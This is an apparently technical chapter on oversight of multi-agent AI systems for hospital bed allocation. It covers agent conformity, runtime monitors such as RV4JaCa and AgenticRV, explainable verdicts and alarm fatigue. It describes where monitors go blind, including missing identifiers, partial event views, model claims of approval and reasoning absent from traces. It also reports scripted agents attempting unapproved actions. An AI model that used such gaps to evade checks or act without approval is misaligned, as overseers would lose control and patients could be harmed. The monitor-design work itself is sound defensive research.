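Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

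0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.008) = 98.5 per cent.

If all three agents copy one source that is right 80 per cent of the time, they always agree but are still right only 80 per cent of the time, so two of the three answers add no information.

Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. The next table covers the case where they copy one source on some questions and answer independently on the rest.

| Questions on which they copy | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
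|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 98.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 95.2% |
| 1 in 5 | 62% | 92.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 76% | 86.3% |
| All | 100% | 80% |

If the agents copy on one question in five, a unanimous answer is wrong 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent if they never copy. Designers can check for this by measuring how often the agents agree. Three independent agents with this accuracy should agree only about half the time. If they agree far more often, they may be sharing a source, or some questions may be much easier than others.

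Agents can make the same mistake without communicating, for example because they read the same patient record, run on the same language model or are all missing the same hospital rule. They can also abandon a correct answer after reading what the others wrote.

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how pressure to agree affects accuracy. Three agents running on different language models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then revised their answers twice after reading each other's. Two versions of the experiment differed only in whether the prompts described the agents' influence on one another as strongly positive or strongly negative.

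On questions where the agents at first disagreed, they ended up agreeing unanimously 76.9 per cent of the time in the positive version, compared with 33.8 per cent in the negative version. But their unanimous answers were correct less often, 58.4 per cent of the time compared with 66.9 per cent. As a result, the agents were unanimously wrong on 32.0 per cent of these questions in the positive version and 11.2 per cent in the negative version.

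The effect varied between models. A team of GPT models became more likely to agree in only one of six comparisons. Across both teams and two sets of questions, accuracy was lower in 10 of 12 comparisons when the prompt described the agents' relations as fully positive than when it left relations out. Describing them as neutral lowered accuracy in all 12. Designers who want correct answers should therefore be wary of telling agents to trust their colleagues.

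Zhou and colleagues found even stronger conformity in small models. When the two other agents were both wrong and showed only their answers, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 73.0 to 5.4 per cent. The same model, trained to work alone, scored 64.9 per cent. This is an extreme case, because one of the other agents had always been right during training, so the model had learned that copying usually works.

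One remedy is to make the model assess the other agents' past answers before it sees the new question. It writes a short profile of each agent's reliability and uses these profiles when reading the new answers. Without further training, this raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on a set of programming problems from 50.0 to 75.7 per cent. The test was easy because one agent was always right and the other always wrong, and agents' track records in a hospital would be less clear-cut.

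A simpler precaution is to have each agent answer before it reads the others' answers, and to save these first answers in the trace. The system can then report how many agents agreed at the start and what each had consulted. For Patient8, the operator would see that the advice against isolation was based on a single record in which the swab result was still pending, and could call the laboratory before putting anyone else in the room.

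## Checking messages and actions while the system runs

Software that traces a failure to an agent can start only after somebody notices the failure, and by then Patient8 may have spent a night in the wrong bed. In runtime verification, a program checks the trace while the agents are still adding to it and raises an alarm as soon as they break a rule. This can catch some of the mistakes that lead to bad bookings, such as the use of an exception that nobody approved, but it can't establish that 201a is the best bed.

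### Events, rules and verdicts

An event is a single entry in the trace, such as a message from the assistant to the optimiser. A formal rule divides all possible traces into those that comply with it and those that don't. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* splits runtime verification into three tasks: specifying how the system should behave, generating a monitor from the specification, and connecting the monitor to the system so that it receives events.

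The monitor gives a verdict after each event. The run is still going on, so the verdict has to allow for everything that might happen next. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, describe three verdicts:

- Satisfied: the trace will comply with the rule however it continues.
- Violated: the trace will break the rule however it continues.
- Undecided: some continuations comply and others don't.

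Suppose the assistant must consult the ontology agent before it first suggests a bed. When the operator asks for a bed, the verdict is undecided. It becomes permanently satisfied if the assistant then consults the ontology agent, or permanently violated if the assistant suggests a bed first.

Many useful rules can never reach the verdict "satisfied". For example, if a rule requires the assistant to consult the ontology agent before every suggestion, the next suggestion could always break it, so the best possible result is a long series of undecided verdicts.

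### Why a rule about answers needs a deadline

"Every question eventually gets an answer" sounds like a reasonable rule for a chatbot, but monitoring it is pointless. In temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, the rule is

□(question → ◇answer)

where □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment".

If the operator has been waiting an hour for a reply, the trace does not yet violate the rule, because the assistant could still answer in the next second and then answer every later question. If the assistant has answered every question so far, the rule is not permanently satisfied, because the operator could ask another one that never gets an answer. Both kinds of continuation are possible after any finite trace, so the verdict is always undecided. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) concludes that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for a rule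 of this kind.

A deadline makes violations detectable. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give the example of a request that must receive a grant within 5 time units. For the chatbot, the rule could be

□(question → ◇≤30 seconds answer)

If 30 seconds pass without an answer, the verdict is "violated", because no later event can repair the trace. The rule still can't be permanently satisfied, because another question could always follow. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) uses the same remedy, a deadline, for a robot that must leave for its charging station within a set time after its battery runs low.

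Adding a deadline changes what the rule requires. An answer after 31 seconds complies with the original rule but violates the new one, so designers should choose a limit that matters to staff. The monitor also needs a clock, because no message arrives to trigger a check if the assistant stays silent. Grosen and colleagues give the monitor the current time as well as the trace, so its verdict can change even when nothing happens.

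Designers can avoid measuring time by writing a rule about the order of events instead. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) gives the example of a rule that forbids a second request before the first is granted. A monitor can report a violation as soon as the second request arrives. But an assistant that never answers does not break this rule if the operator keeps waiting without making a second request.

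### How RV4JaCa checks the agents' messages

RV4JaCa, the system that Engelmann and colleagues presented in 2022, adds runtime verification to agents that run on JaCaMo, the platform behind the bed-allocation system. It works in four steps:

1. A sniffer reads every message between the agents. JaCaMo already provides one, so developers don't have to change the agents' code.
2. A converter turns each message into an event in JSON, a common text format for data. The event gives the message's identifier, sender, receiver and content, whether it is a reply, and its "performative", meaning the kind of message it is, such as a question or an assertion.
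3. The converter sends the event to the monitor, a separate program that can run on another computer. The monitor returns "violated" or "unknown", which is another name for undecided.
4. After a violation, the converter adds a belief to the monitor agent, which can then warn the other agents. The monitor agent does no checking of its own, and it does nothing about a violation unless developers have programmed a reaction.

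Because the checks are separate, the validator's developers can concentrate on validating plans and leave changes of topic to the monitor. Developers can also replace the monitor with any other that reads JSON. Alternatively, they can save the events to a file and check them after the run, which uses less computing power while the agents are working but is too late to give a warning.

A longer 2023 article by Engelmann and colleagues includes the log of a violation. The assistant had suggested bed 2233 for one patient and asked the operator to confirm. The operator instead asked whether bed 3134 was suitable for another patient. The monitor reported a violation, the monitor agent warned the assistant, and the chatbot asked the operator to answer its earlier question first.

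According to the log, the ontology agent had already started to check bed 3134 when the warning came, because the sniffer observes messages but does not hold them back. A late warning does no harm when the message only asks for information, but a warning about a booking might arrive after the database agent has recorded the booking. In this case the warning came before the chatbot's next reply. Engelmann and colleagues did not run performance tests, so it is unclear whether warnings would still arrive in time with many operators at work.

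### The rule on changing topic

Engelmann and colleagues publish two rules for the bed-allocation system. One prevents the operator from leaving a validation unfinished. Once the operator has asked the assistant to validate a plan and received a result, they must settle the plan by choosing one of four options before raising anything else.

The rules are in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML). Ancona, Franceschini and colleagues, in *RML*, present it as a simple but powerful language for checking the traces of single runs. A rule in RML begins by defining types of event, listing the fields that an event of each type must contain. For example, this defines a request for validation:

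```
request matches {performative: 'question', sender: 'operator',
    receiver: 'assistant', content: {name: 'getValidationResult'}};
```

The rest of the rule gives the permitted order of events. With simpler names, the rule on changing topic is:

```
Main       = Validation*;
Validation = request Reply;
Reply      = (result Decision) \/ empty_reply;
Decision   = choice Reply;
```

Items written side by side must occur in that order. The sign `\/` means "or", and `*` means zero or more times. A validation therefore starts with a request and a reply. If the reply contains a result, the operator must choose one of the four options, and the assistant must reply to that choice. Otherwise, the validation ends.

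Here is a conversation that complies with the rule:

| Message | What the rule allows next |
|---|---|
| The operator asks the assistant to validate a plan | A reply from the assistant |
| The assistant reports that one placement breaks a hospital rule | One of the operator's four options |
| The operator chooses to carry out only the valid part | A reply from the assistant |
| The assistant confirms, with no further result | Another request for validation |

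The verdict is "undecided" after every message. Suppose the operator responds to the assistant's report by asking whether bed 203b is free. The rule allows only the four options at that point, so the verdict becomes "violated".

RML has four verdicts because it splits "undecided" in two. According to the official guide to RML, "maybe true" means the trace is correct so far, and "maybe false" means it is not correct yet but could become so. In the compliant conversation, the verdict is "maybe false" from the request until the assistant confirms, and then "maybe true". At the end of a shift, a manager could look for "maybe false" verdicts to find conversations that stopped halfway. RV4JaCa's monitor reports only "unknown" or "violated", so it does not pass on this distinction.

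The rule covers only the order of messages. An operator could put an infectious patient in a shared room without breaking it, so a record with no violations is a poor reason to trust the choice of bed.

### The rule on answering questions

The other published rule applies to any two agents. After one agent asks another a question, the next message has to be the answer:

```
Main = {let a, b; question(a, b) answer(b, a)}*;
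```

The variables `a` and `b` stand for the two agents. When a question arrives, the monitor sets `a` to the question's sender and `b` to its receiver, and the rule then allows only an answer from `b` to `a`. The braces limit the variables to one exchange, so the next question can involve different agents.

The compliant conversation about a plan also satisfies this rule, because both of the operator's messages count as questions and the assistant answers each one. The conversation in which the operator changes the topic to bed 203b satisfies it too, because the assistant had already answered the request for validation. That conversation violates only the rule on changing topic. If the operator sends another question while the assistant is still working on the request, the conversation violates both rules.

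But the rule on answering questions also flags normal behaviour. Engelmann and colleagues explain that the assistant exchanges messages with the validator and the optimiser before it replies about a plan. When the operator's request arrives, the monitor sets `a` to the operator and `b` to the assistant. The next message is the assistant's question to the validator rather than an answer to the operator, so the verdict becomes violated.

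Engelmann and colleagues confirm this reading of the notation. They state that any message other than the corresponding answer is a violation, and that RV4JaCa sends the monitor all messages between agents.

The printed rule on changing topic has the same problem. It also forbids every topic except validation, even after the operator has settled a plan, because the only message it allows then is another validation request. Engelmann and colleagues clearly intended to allow new topics at that point.

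In the published log, the operator first asks for a suggestion, and the assistant consults the optimiser before replying. This violates both printed rules, but the log shows no warning until the operator changes the topic. The monitor in that test presumably received only some of the messages or used different versions of the rules.

### Two ways to repair the rules

One repair is to select which events the rule applies to. RML has a filter, `>>`, for this purpose. If `with_operator` matches every message between the operator and the assistant, the rule on answering questions becomes:

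```
Main = with_operator >> {let a, b; question(a, b) answer(b, a)}*;
```

The rule now ignores the assistant's messages to the validator. The same filter works for the rule on changing topic, which also needs a way to allow other subjects between validations:

```
Main = with_operator >> (other \/ Validation)*;
```

Here `other` matches any message except a request for validation. The operator can discuss anything before and after a validation, but still has to settle a plan once the assistant has reported on it.

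The other repair is to let conversations overlap. RML's shuffle operator, `|`, allows the events of several sequences to mix, provided that each sequence keeps its own order:

```
Main = (question('operator', 'assistant') answer('assistant', 'operator'))*
     | (question('assistant', 'validator') answer('validator', 'assistant'))*
     | (question('assistant', 'optimiser') answer('optimiser', 'assistant'))*;
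```

The table compares the three versions of the rule on answering questions. In the last row, the assistant repeats its question without waiting for the validator.

| Message | As published | With selected events | With overlapping conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator asks the assistant to validate a plan | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| The assistant asks the validator to check it | Violated | Undecided (ignored) | Undecided |
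| The assistant asks the validator again | Violated | Undecided (ignored) | Violated |

Selecting events is simpler and is enough to keep the operator's conversation in order. Letting conversations overlap also exposes faults among the agents, but developers have to add a line for every pair of agents that exchange questions. The published version uses variables, so it covers new agents automatically.

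Neither repair detects when the validator never answers and the assistant keeps waiting. Developers would have to add a deadline for the answer. An RML monitor gives a verdict only when it receives an event, so developers would also have to send it regular clock signals.

### Monitoring language-model agents

Language-model agents may also call tools, change records or hand tasks to agents on other computers. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a system for monitoring such actions. Ferrando also worked on RV4JaCa.

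AgenticRV has an adapter for each framework or protocol the agents use. The adapter turns their actions into events with a common format. Each monitor receives only the parts of these events it needs, in a form it can process. A policy then combines the monitors' verdicts and determines the response.

AgenticRV's main advance over RV4JaCa is that it can prevent some actions. For example, when an agent tries to call a tool, the adapter can hold the call until the monitors return their verdicts, then release or block it. At other points, such as when a remote agent reports progress, the adapter can only record what happened.

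A hospital could use this to hold a request to book 201a until a monitor finds the nurse's approval. The approval would have to come from a source the hospital trusts, such as an entry made under the nurse's own login, because, as Ferrando points out, a model's statement that someone has approved an action is not evidence of approval.

### What a monitor has to receive

A monitor can't check a rule if its events leave out the information that the rule depends on. Ferrando makes this exact. Let view(t) be what the monitor receives from a trace t, and let answer(t) be the correct answer to the question it is supposed to settle. The view is sufficient if, for any two traces t and t′ that could occur,

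view(t) = view(t′) implies answer(t) = answer(t′).

A monitor can be right about every run only if any two runs that look the same to it have the same correct answer. Otherwise it will be wrong about at least one of them, because it receives the same input both times and has to give the same verdict. If the condition holds, a correct monitor is possible in principle, but someone still has to write it.

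The booking for Patient8 would test this condition. The nurse first granted the exception for bed 202b and later agreed to its use in the search that found 201a. If the monitor receives only "exception approved", it cannot distinguish a run in which the assistant asked again from one in which it reused the exception without permission. The events need to specify which search or bed each approval covers.

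Ferrando demonstrated a similar failure with an agent that handles computer incidents and may report an incident only after someone has approved the report. In seven scripted runs, the agent made eight attempts to send a report, six of them unsafe. Two monitors that received all the events and identifiers blocked the six unsafe reports and allowed the two safe ones. When Ferrando removed the identifiers that linked approvals to incidents, the system allowed a report about one incident on the basis of an approval for another. When the monitor that checked approvals received events from only one of the two adapters, it received no record of any approval, so the system blocked both safe reports.

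Even leaving out events that seem irrelevant can change a rule's meaning. Suppose an approval is valid for six steps, and the monitor measures this by counting the events it receives. If the developers stop sending the monitor routine diagnostic steps, old approvals will seem more recent than they are. The filter in the repaired RV4JaCa rules has a similar effect, because it makes "the next message" mean the next message between the operator and the assistant.

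### Attempted and completed actions

If a system blocks a bed booking, an auditor may want to know about the attempt, but the database must not show the patient in the bed. Ferrando therefore distinguishes attempts from completed actions.

Confusing the monitor's verdict with the decision to block a request can stop the system from working. Suppose an agent requests a booking without the nurse's approval, which the rules forbid. The verdict becomes "violated" and stays that way even if the system blocks the request. If the system blocks everything while the verdict is "violated", it will also reject the next request, even if the nurse has approved it.

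Ferrando recommends checking whether the current request is acceptable given what has actually happened. The nurse's approval then allows the second request, and a separate monitor can record the first attempt for auditors. Resetting the monitor after each blocked request is not a good alternative, because it could erase approvals that are still valid or the fact that a nurse has withdrawn one.

Checks of this kind can guarantee safety under certain conditions. Let u be the sequence of completed actions and x the action that an agent is requesting. The system releases x only if u followed by x is safe. At the start no action has taken place, so the sequence is safe, and every released action keeps it safe. This argument requires four things:

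- Every action passes through the check.
- The system checks and completes one action at a time.
- The monitor rejects every unsafe action.
- The system blocks an action if the monitor rejects it or fails to respond.

Any of these could fail in a hospital. If two agents request the last free bed at the same moment, both checks may find it empty and both bookings may go through. If the system blocks every action when a monitor fails, a software fault could stop all bookings. Since an operator makes the final decision, the hospital might prefer to let bookings continue with a warning that the check is not working.

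### An experiment with two monitors

Ferrando's main experiment tested whether different monitors can work together. It used another version of the incident-handling agent, which can apply a fix and send a report. One monitor checked the order of actions. It allowed a fix only if someone had approved it within the last six steps and the agent had saved a backup within the last three. It also rejected reports labeled "secret", but did not receive their text. The other monitor received only the text and destination of each report. It rejected reports that were addressed to unapproved destinations or contained a particular marker for a secret key.

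Seven scripted runs included 34 requests to use a tool, of which six were unsafe.

| Monitors in use | Unsafe requests that went through | Safe requests that the system blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Order of actions only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Content of reports only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

The monitor that checked order missed a report sent to an unapproved destination and a secret report with the wrong label. The monitor that checked content missed a fix made without approval and another whose approval was too old.

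In a hospital, a records agent might report "no infection" when the laboratory result is still pending. A monitor that receives only this label can't detect the mistake, but a second monitor that reads the laboratory record could.

The system blocked all six unsafe requests, but this is weak evidence of how often it would succeed in practice, because Ferrando wrote the runs to contain problems that the monitors could detect. No language model chose the actions in this experiment. In four further runs, a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, chose them. The order monitor allowed the one safe run and blocked the unsafe action in each of the other three. These runs show that the parts work together, but they are too few to measure reliability.

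AgenticRV with one monitor lengthened a very simple run from 0.2 to 1.3 milliseconds, a delay nobody would notice while waiting for a language model. However, that monitor did no real work, and a slower one would add more delay.

### Monitoring, testing and model checking

Testing means trying the system on chosen cases, usually before people depend on it. *Lifelong verification of software systems* (2014) notes that testers have to imitate users' behaviour, whereas monitoring after deployment deals with real users but slows the system down. Model checking examines every possible behaviour of a formal model of the system. It can prove that the model never breaks a rule, but somebody has to build an accurate model, and there may be too many possible states to examine. Monitoring needs no model and, as Amara and colleagues point out, can work on systems whose internal workings are unknown,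 so it suits language-model agents well. However, its verdicts apply only to the current run, and it may detect a fault only when a patient is already waiting for the bed. Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore use model checking for the parts of a system that it can handle and monitors for the rest. The bed-allocation system could similarly use tests for the optimiser's suggestions, model checking for the rules of conversation between agents, and monitoring for unexpected behaviour by operators and language models.

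## Turning a monitor's verdict into an explanation

A verdict of "violated" means that some message broke some rule. An operator deciding what to do about bed 201a also needs to know which events broke the rule, why the hospital has that rule, whether the violation affects the suggestion, and what steps to take next. The monitor can supply the events because it has just processed them. People who know the rule and the hospital's work have to supply the rest.

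### Verdicts that come with reasons

*Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Lima, Herasimau and colleagues) presents a monitor that returns a proof with each verdict. Metric temporal logic is temporal logic with time limits, such as the 30-second deadline for an answer. The proof starts with the verdict on the whole rule and works down through the rule's parts to single events.

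Suppose the nurse approves the exception to the rule on age groups and then withdraws it. The assistant may search with an exception only if a nurse approved it within the last 10 minutes and has not withdrawn it since. As a formula, this is

search_with_exception → (¬withdrawn S≤10 minutes approved)

where ¬ means "not" and S means "since". The monitor receives four events:

| Event | Time | What happens |
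|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00 | The nurse approves the exception |
| 2 | 14:04 | The nurse withdraws it |
| 3 | 14:05 | The optimiser reports that a search without the exception found no bed |
| 4 | 14:06 | The assistant asks the optimiser to search with the exception |

At event 4, an ordinary monitor would return only "violated". In plain words, the proof would be:

- The search at event 4 broke the rule.
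  - Event 4 was a search with the exception.
  - No approval was in force.
    - The nurse withdrew the approval at event 2.
    - Nobody approved the exception at event 2, 3 or 4.

The proof omits the approval at event 1 because the withdrawal cancelled it. If the nurse had never approved the exception, the verdict would be the same, but the proof would show that no event in the last 10 minutes was an approval. The operator would then ask for an approval instead of asking why the nurse had withdrawn one.

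The monitor looks for the smallest proof, because small proofs tend to be easier to understand. In one published example, the same violation has three valid proofs, of six, six and nine steps. But the smallest proof can leave out information the operator needs. Suppose the rule also required a written reason, and both the approval and the reason were missing. Either omission is enough to prove the violation, so the smallest proof includes only one. The operator could fix that one, search again and get another warning. The proof also covers only the last 10 minutes, so an approval that expired a minute ago looks the same as one that never existed. An explainer for hospital staff would have to add these missing facts.

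The proofs can also be used to check the monitor itself. Monitoring algorithms are complicated and may contain mistakes, so Lima and colleagues wrote a separate program that checks each proof, and proved that program correct. On traces of 100,000 events, their monitor was about as fast as most competitors for rules about the past and slightly slower for rules that also covered the future, though it used more memory. They present the proofs as explanations for end users but did not test whether users understand them.

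### What WhyMon revealed about a rule

In *WHYMON*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel extend the method to events that carry data, so one rule can cover every patient and bed. Their tool, WhyMon, shows a table with a row for each moment in the trace and a column for each part of the rule. Clicking a verdict highlights the entries that justify it.

In a test, WhyMon checked login records against a rule for detecting stolen accounts. The rule flags a user who logs in from one country and then, within about two and a half minutes, from another. In an excerpt covering 150 moments, WhyMon found a login attempt from Romania on an account that someone had just used from Norway. The dataset lists this attempt as a takeover.

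The explanations also exposed a mistake in an early version of the rule, which tested whether the user had left the old country between the two logins. The test always failed because the rule counted users who did nothing as still being there. A similar display might have helped with RV4JaCa's published rule on answering questions, which treats the assistant's normal question to the validator as a violation. The proof would have identified that question as the cause, and a developer would probably have seen that the error was in the rule rather than the agents.

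WhyMon's interface does not handle complicated rules well once a trace has more than 500 moments. Even the faster version without the interface took 48 minutes to process 51 minutes of login records. The developers therefore suggest finding violations with a faster monitor and using WhyMon to explain the relevant part of the trace. This seems practical for a hospital, where violations should be rare. However, WhyMon is only known to have helped its own developers, who are experts in temporal logic.

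### A valid proof from a faulty trace

*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether pilots and controllers follow the rules for radio instructions. Software transcribes their speech, a language model turns the transcript into events, and a monitor reports each violation with the obligation and the events behind it. A proof of a violation can be valid even though the events in it never happened, because the transcription or the language model can introduce errors.

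The monitor gave the right verdict in all 1,495 situations the researchers constructed from known events. In three hours of real traffic with 12 violations, the complete system found 11 of them (a recall of 0.92) and made about 3 false reports (a precision of 0.79). With a different language model, it found only 4. The rules were the same, so the additional mistakes came from the events the monitor received.

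Luvini and colleagues also point out that an authorisation may seem to be missing because someone gave it before the trace began. The nurse might have approved the exception by telephone before the operator opened the chatbot. A warning should therefore read "no approval on record" rather than "nobody approved this", because the monitor can only check what the trace contains.

### Linking a violation to the reason for the rule

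Each of the air traffic monitor's rules has a source in international aviation standards, but most of its deadlines do not. For example, the researchers chose to give pilots 30 seconds to repeat an instruction. Similarly, a hospital's policy might require a nurse's approval without specifying a 10-minute limit. An operator who finds a deadline too short needs to know who chose it.

Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2025), in *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, connect an agent's decisions to the requirements behind them. Developers and experts in the subject first write each requirement as a user story, which states who wants something and why. They add a system story, which states when the agent may choose each plan. An invented example for bed allocation is:

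A bed manager wants the assistant to use an exception only with a nurse's approval, so that a nurse judges the risk to both patients.

Scenario: search with an exception
  Given I believe that an approval is in force
  When I adopt the goal of finding another bed
  Then the plan "search with exception" is applicable
```

Whenever the agent makes a decision, it records the trigger, the beliefs it consulted, the criteria it applied and the action it took. The record of the criteria includes an identifier for the relevant story. If someone asks "Why did you search with the exception?", the explainer goes through five steps:

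1. It finds the record of that decision.
2. It reads the story's identifier.
3. It retrieves the story from a database of requirements.
4. It consults the verification reports to confirm that the decision complied with the story.
5. It combines this information into an answer.

The published example again uses the coffee-seeking agent. When asked why it selected kitchen coffee, the agent replies that it believed that it had no money, that a staff card was available and that Ann was not in her office. It then refers to the story it applied.

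The conditions in a system story concern what the agent believes, which may be out of date. Suppose the nurse withdrew the approval but the assistant failed to delete its belief about it. The assistant's search would comply with the story, because it still believed the approval was in force, but a monitor that reads the messages would report a violation. A developer with both results could tell that the assistant chose its plan correctly and that the fault lies in how it updates its beliefs.

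The link also depends on developers attaching the right identifier. If they attach the wrong one, the answer will cite a real requirement that had nothing to do with the decision. Rodriguez and colleagues showed that their system detects errors they had planted and produces explanations that refer to requirements. They did not test the system on users. Their coffee example has only one agent, so it does not show how to use this method to explain a joint result.

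### One violation, written for three readers

The table describes the search at 14:06 for an operator, a developer and an auditor. The details are invented, and the explanations assume that the search returned bed 201a.

| Reader | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Operator | "Please don't book 201a yet. I found it by using the nurse's exception to the age-group rule, but the nurse withdrew that exception at 14:04. A nurse has to judge whether these two patients can safely share a room. Please ask the nurse about 201a. A search without the exception found no bed." |
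| Developer | "Rule exception_in_force violated at event 4. Withdrawal at event 2; no approval at events 2 to 4. The assistant's decision record at event 4 still contains the belief approval_in_force. Check the plan that handles withdrawals." |
| Auditor | "At 14:06 the system searched for a bed for Patient8 with an exception that nurse N12 had withdrawn at 14:04. Hospital policy requires a nurse's approval; the bed manager set the 10-minute limit. The operator received a warning at 14:06, consulted N12 and did not book the bed. Rules version 3.2." |

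Only the events in these explanations come from the monitor's proof. The connection to bed 201a comes from the optimiser's reply, and the advice to ask the nurse comes from someone who knows how the ward works. The auditor's version can't be produced until the operator has responded.

The advice matters because a warning is useful only if it leads to a better action. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, the monitors passed the usual checks of detection and timing in 61 of 75 cases. Yet for robots with strong control programs, the study found no evidence that any type of monitor reduced costs compared with never intervening.

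An operator who has just watched the nurse withdraw the exception may need only the first two sentences of the warning. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested spoken warnings on 114 people who were watching four simulated drones for problems. One assistant described every problem in full. Another left out details that participants could fill in from an earlier briefing, which gave it time to mention other problems. Participants understood the shortened warnings almost as reliably and detected more problems. But the researchers controlled what participants knew beforehand, whereas a hospital system would have to guess what the operator remembers.

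### How much a warning should change confidence

Even a well-explained warning may concern a harmless deviation. Suppose a hospital reviews 1,000 sessions and finds that 20 contained an error that affected a patient. The monitor flagged 15 of these, along with 45 sessions in which someone broke a rule harmlessly.

| | Consequential error | No consequential error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 45 | 60 |
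| Not flagged | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A flag is right in 15 of 60 cases, or 25 per cent. An operator should be 98 per cent confident that a session contains no consequential error before looking at the monitor, and 75 per cent confident after seeing a flag. A flag is therefore a good reason to check a suggestion, but not to reject it outright.

If the monitor raises no flag, confidence should rise only from 98 to about 99.5 per cent, since 5 errors remain among the 940 unflagged sessions. The monitor misses a quarter of the errors, and most of that confidence comes from errors being rare to begin with.

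Explanations could make the flags more useful. If they help operators recognise and dismiss 30 of the 45 harmless deviations, half of the remaining 30 flags will be right. This works only if operators don't also dismiss real errors because the explanations make them sound harmless.

### Why repeated false alarms matter

The 45 unhelpful flags are false alarms to an operator, even though the monitor's logic was correct. In each case someone did break a rule, perhaps by asking about another bed before settling a plan.

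Such alarms are common because designers of safety systems set thresholds low, preferring unnecessary warnings to missed dangers. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms can lower operators' trust and make them respond more slowly or less often. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (2018) cites hospital studies in which 80 to 99.4 per cent of clinical alarms were false or required no action, with 96 to 350 alarms per bed per day.

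A review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. Some staff ignored alerts, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched them off. The invented monitor would interrupt only 6 in 100 sessions, so bed managers might tolerate it better than nurses tolerate bedside alarms, though they would still learn that three in four warnings lead to nothing.

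Evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites studies in which false alarms made people less likely to respond, but also simulator studies in which warnings helped drivers brake sooner despite a false-alarm rate above 20 per cent. In their own experiment, Song and Wolfe played beeps while people looked for hazards in dashcam videos. Every beep accompanied a real hazard, and the beeps helped people respond faster even when the timing was slightly wrong.

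The hospital could reduce false alarms by deciding who needs to know when each rule is broken. The monitor could log a harmless change of topic for developers, but warn the operator immediately about the use of a withdrawn exception. Somebody should still review the log, in case a deviation that seemed harmless turns out to affect patients.

### Errors that produce no warning

The five errors could have gone unflagged for several reasons. The system might lack a rule, as it did for infections, or the relevant event might have happened outside the trace, for example when a ward nurse corrected a patient's level of care on paper.

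An agent can also obey every rule while reasoning badly. If a language model misreads "minimal care" as "intensive care" and then sends every message in the right order, a monitor that checks only the order will miss the error. RV4JaCa checks messages, and Engelmann and colleagues leave checks on the agents' "state of mind" to future work. For BDI agents, this could mean checking their stored beliefs. Language models are harder to check because their written reasoning may not reflect how they reached their answers. Ferrando states that AgenticRV is not a method for verifying a model's reasoning.

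Users may still take a monitor's silence as proof that a suggestion is correct. Researchers who study alarms treat this as a separate behaviour from responding to a warning. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* uses the word "reliance" only for accepting the absence of an alarm as accurate, which is a narrower meaning than accepting a system's advice.

The best evidence of the danger comes from medical images. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which software marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Correct marks helped people find cancers, but people missed many more cancers when the software marked the wrong place or nothing at all. Kunar's explanation is that people came to depend on the marks instead of their own judgement.

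People can also rely on missing labels even when they doubt that the labelling is accurate. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), many participants said they had noticed AI-generated images without a label. Whether an image had a label still influenced whether they believed the accompanying news post, even when the labelling was wrong.

Silence did no such harm in Song and Wolfe's experiment, where people responded to a hazard without a beep about as fast as they did in a test with no beeps at all. But every video contained a hazard that participants had to find, so silence could not suggest that the road was safe. Bed managers are in a different position because most of their sessions contain no serious error.

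A monitor could lead to more errors if operators stop checking the sessions it doesn't flag. Suppose operators who check every suggestion catch 16 of the 20 errors without a monitor, leaving 4. If they check only flagged sessions, they will miss the 5 errors in the unflagged ones, even if they catch all the others. If they keep checking everything and still catch 80 per cent of those 5, only 1 error will remain.

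One remedy is to have people check for themselves before they see the result. In Kunar's experiments, participants missed fewer cancers overall when they searched each image before the marks appeared, with no increase in false alarms. When the marks were optional, participants asked for them in only 34 per cent of cases. The participants were not trained to read mammograms, so radiologists might behave differently. People can also search less thoroughly when they expect a second check. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image if they knew software would check it afterwards.

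Experience alone may not teach users how far to trust a monitor. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants often resisted false claims from an unhelpful assistant, but without feedback on who was right, they later trusted it as much as other participants trusted a helpful one. Bed managers rarely find out that a session the monitor didn't flag contained an error, so the hospital would have to look for such errors and report them to staff. It could also replace a green tick with a more accurate message, such as "No violations found in the seven rules checked. Infection risk not checked."

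### Does RV4JaCa make the system more explainable?

Engelmann and colleagues connect monitoring with explanations given in conversation. A person who changes the subject can disrupt the exchange of messages an explanation depends on. RV4JaCa can detect the disruption and warn the agents, which may help them finish the explanation.

The argument is plausible, but it concerns the conditions for giving explanations. RV4JaCa does not produce the explanations, so developers have to write what the operator reads. Following its two published rules does not make an explanation faithful or complete either.

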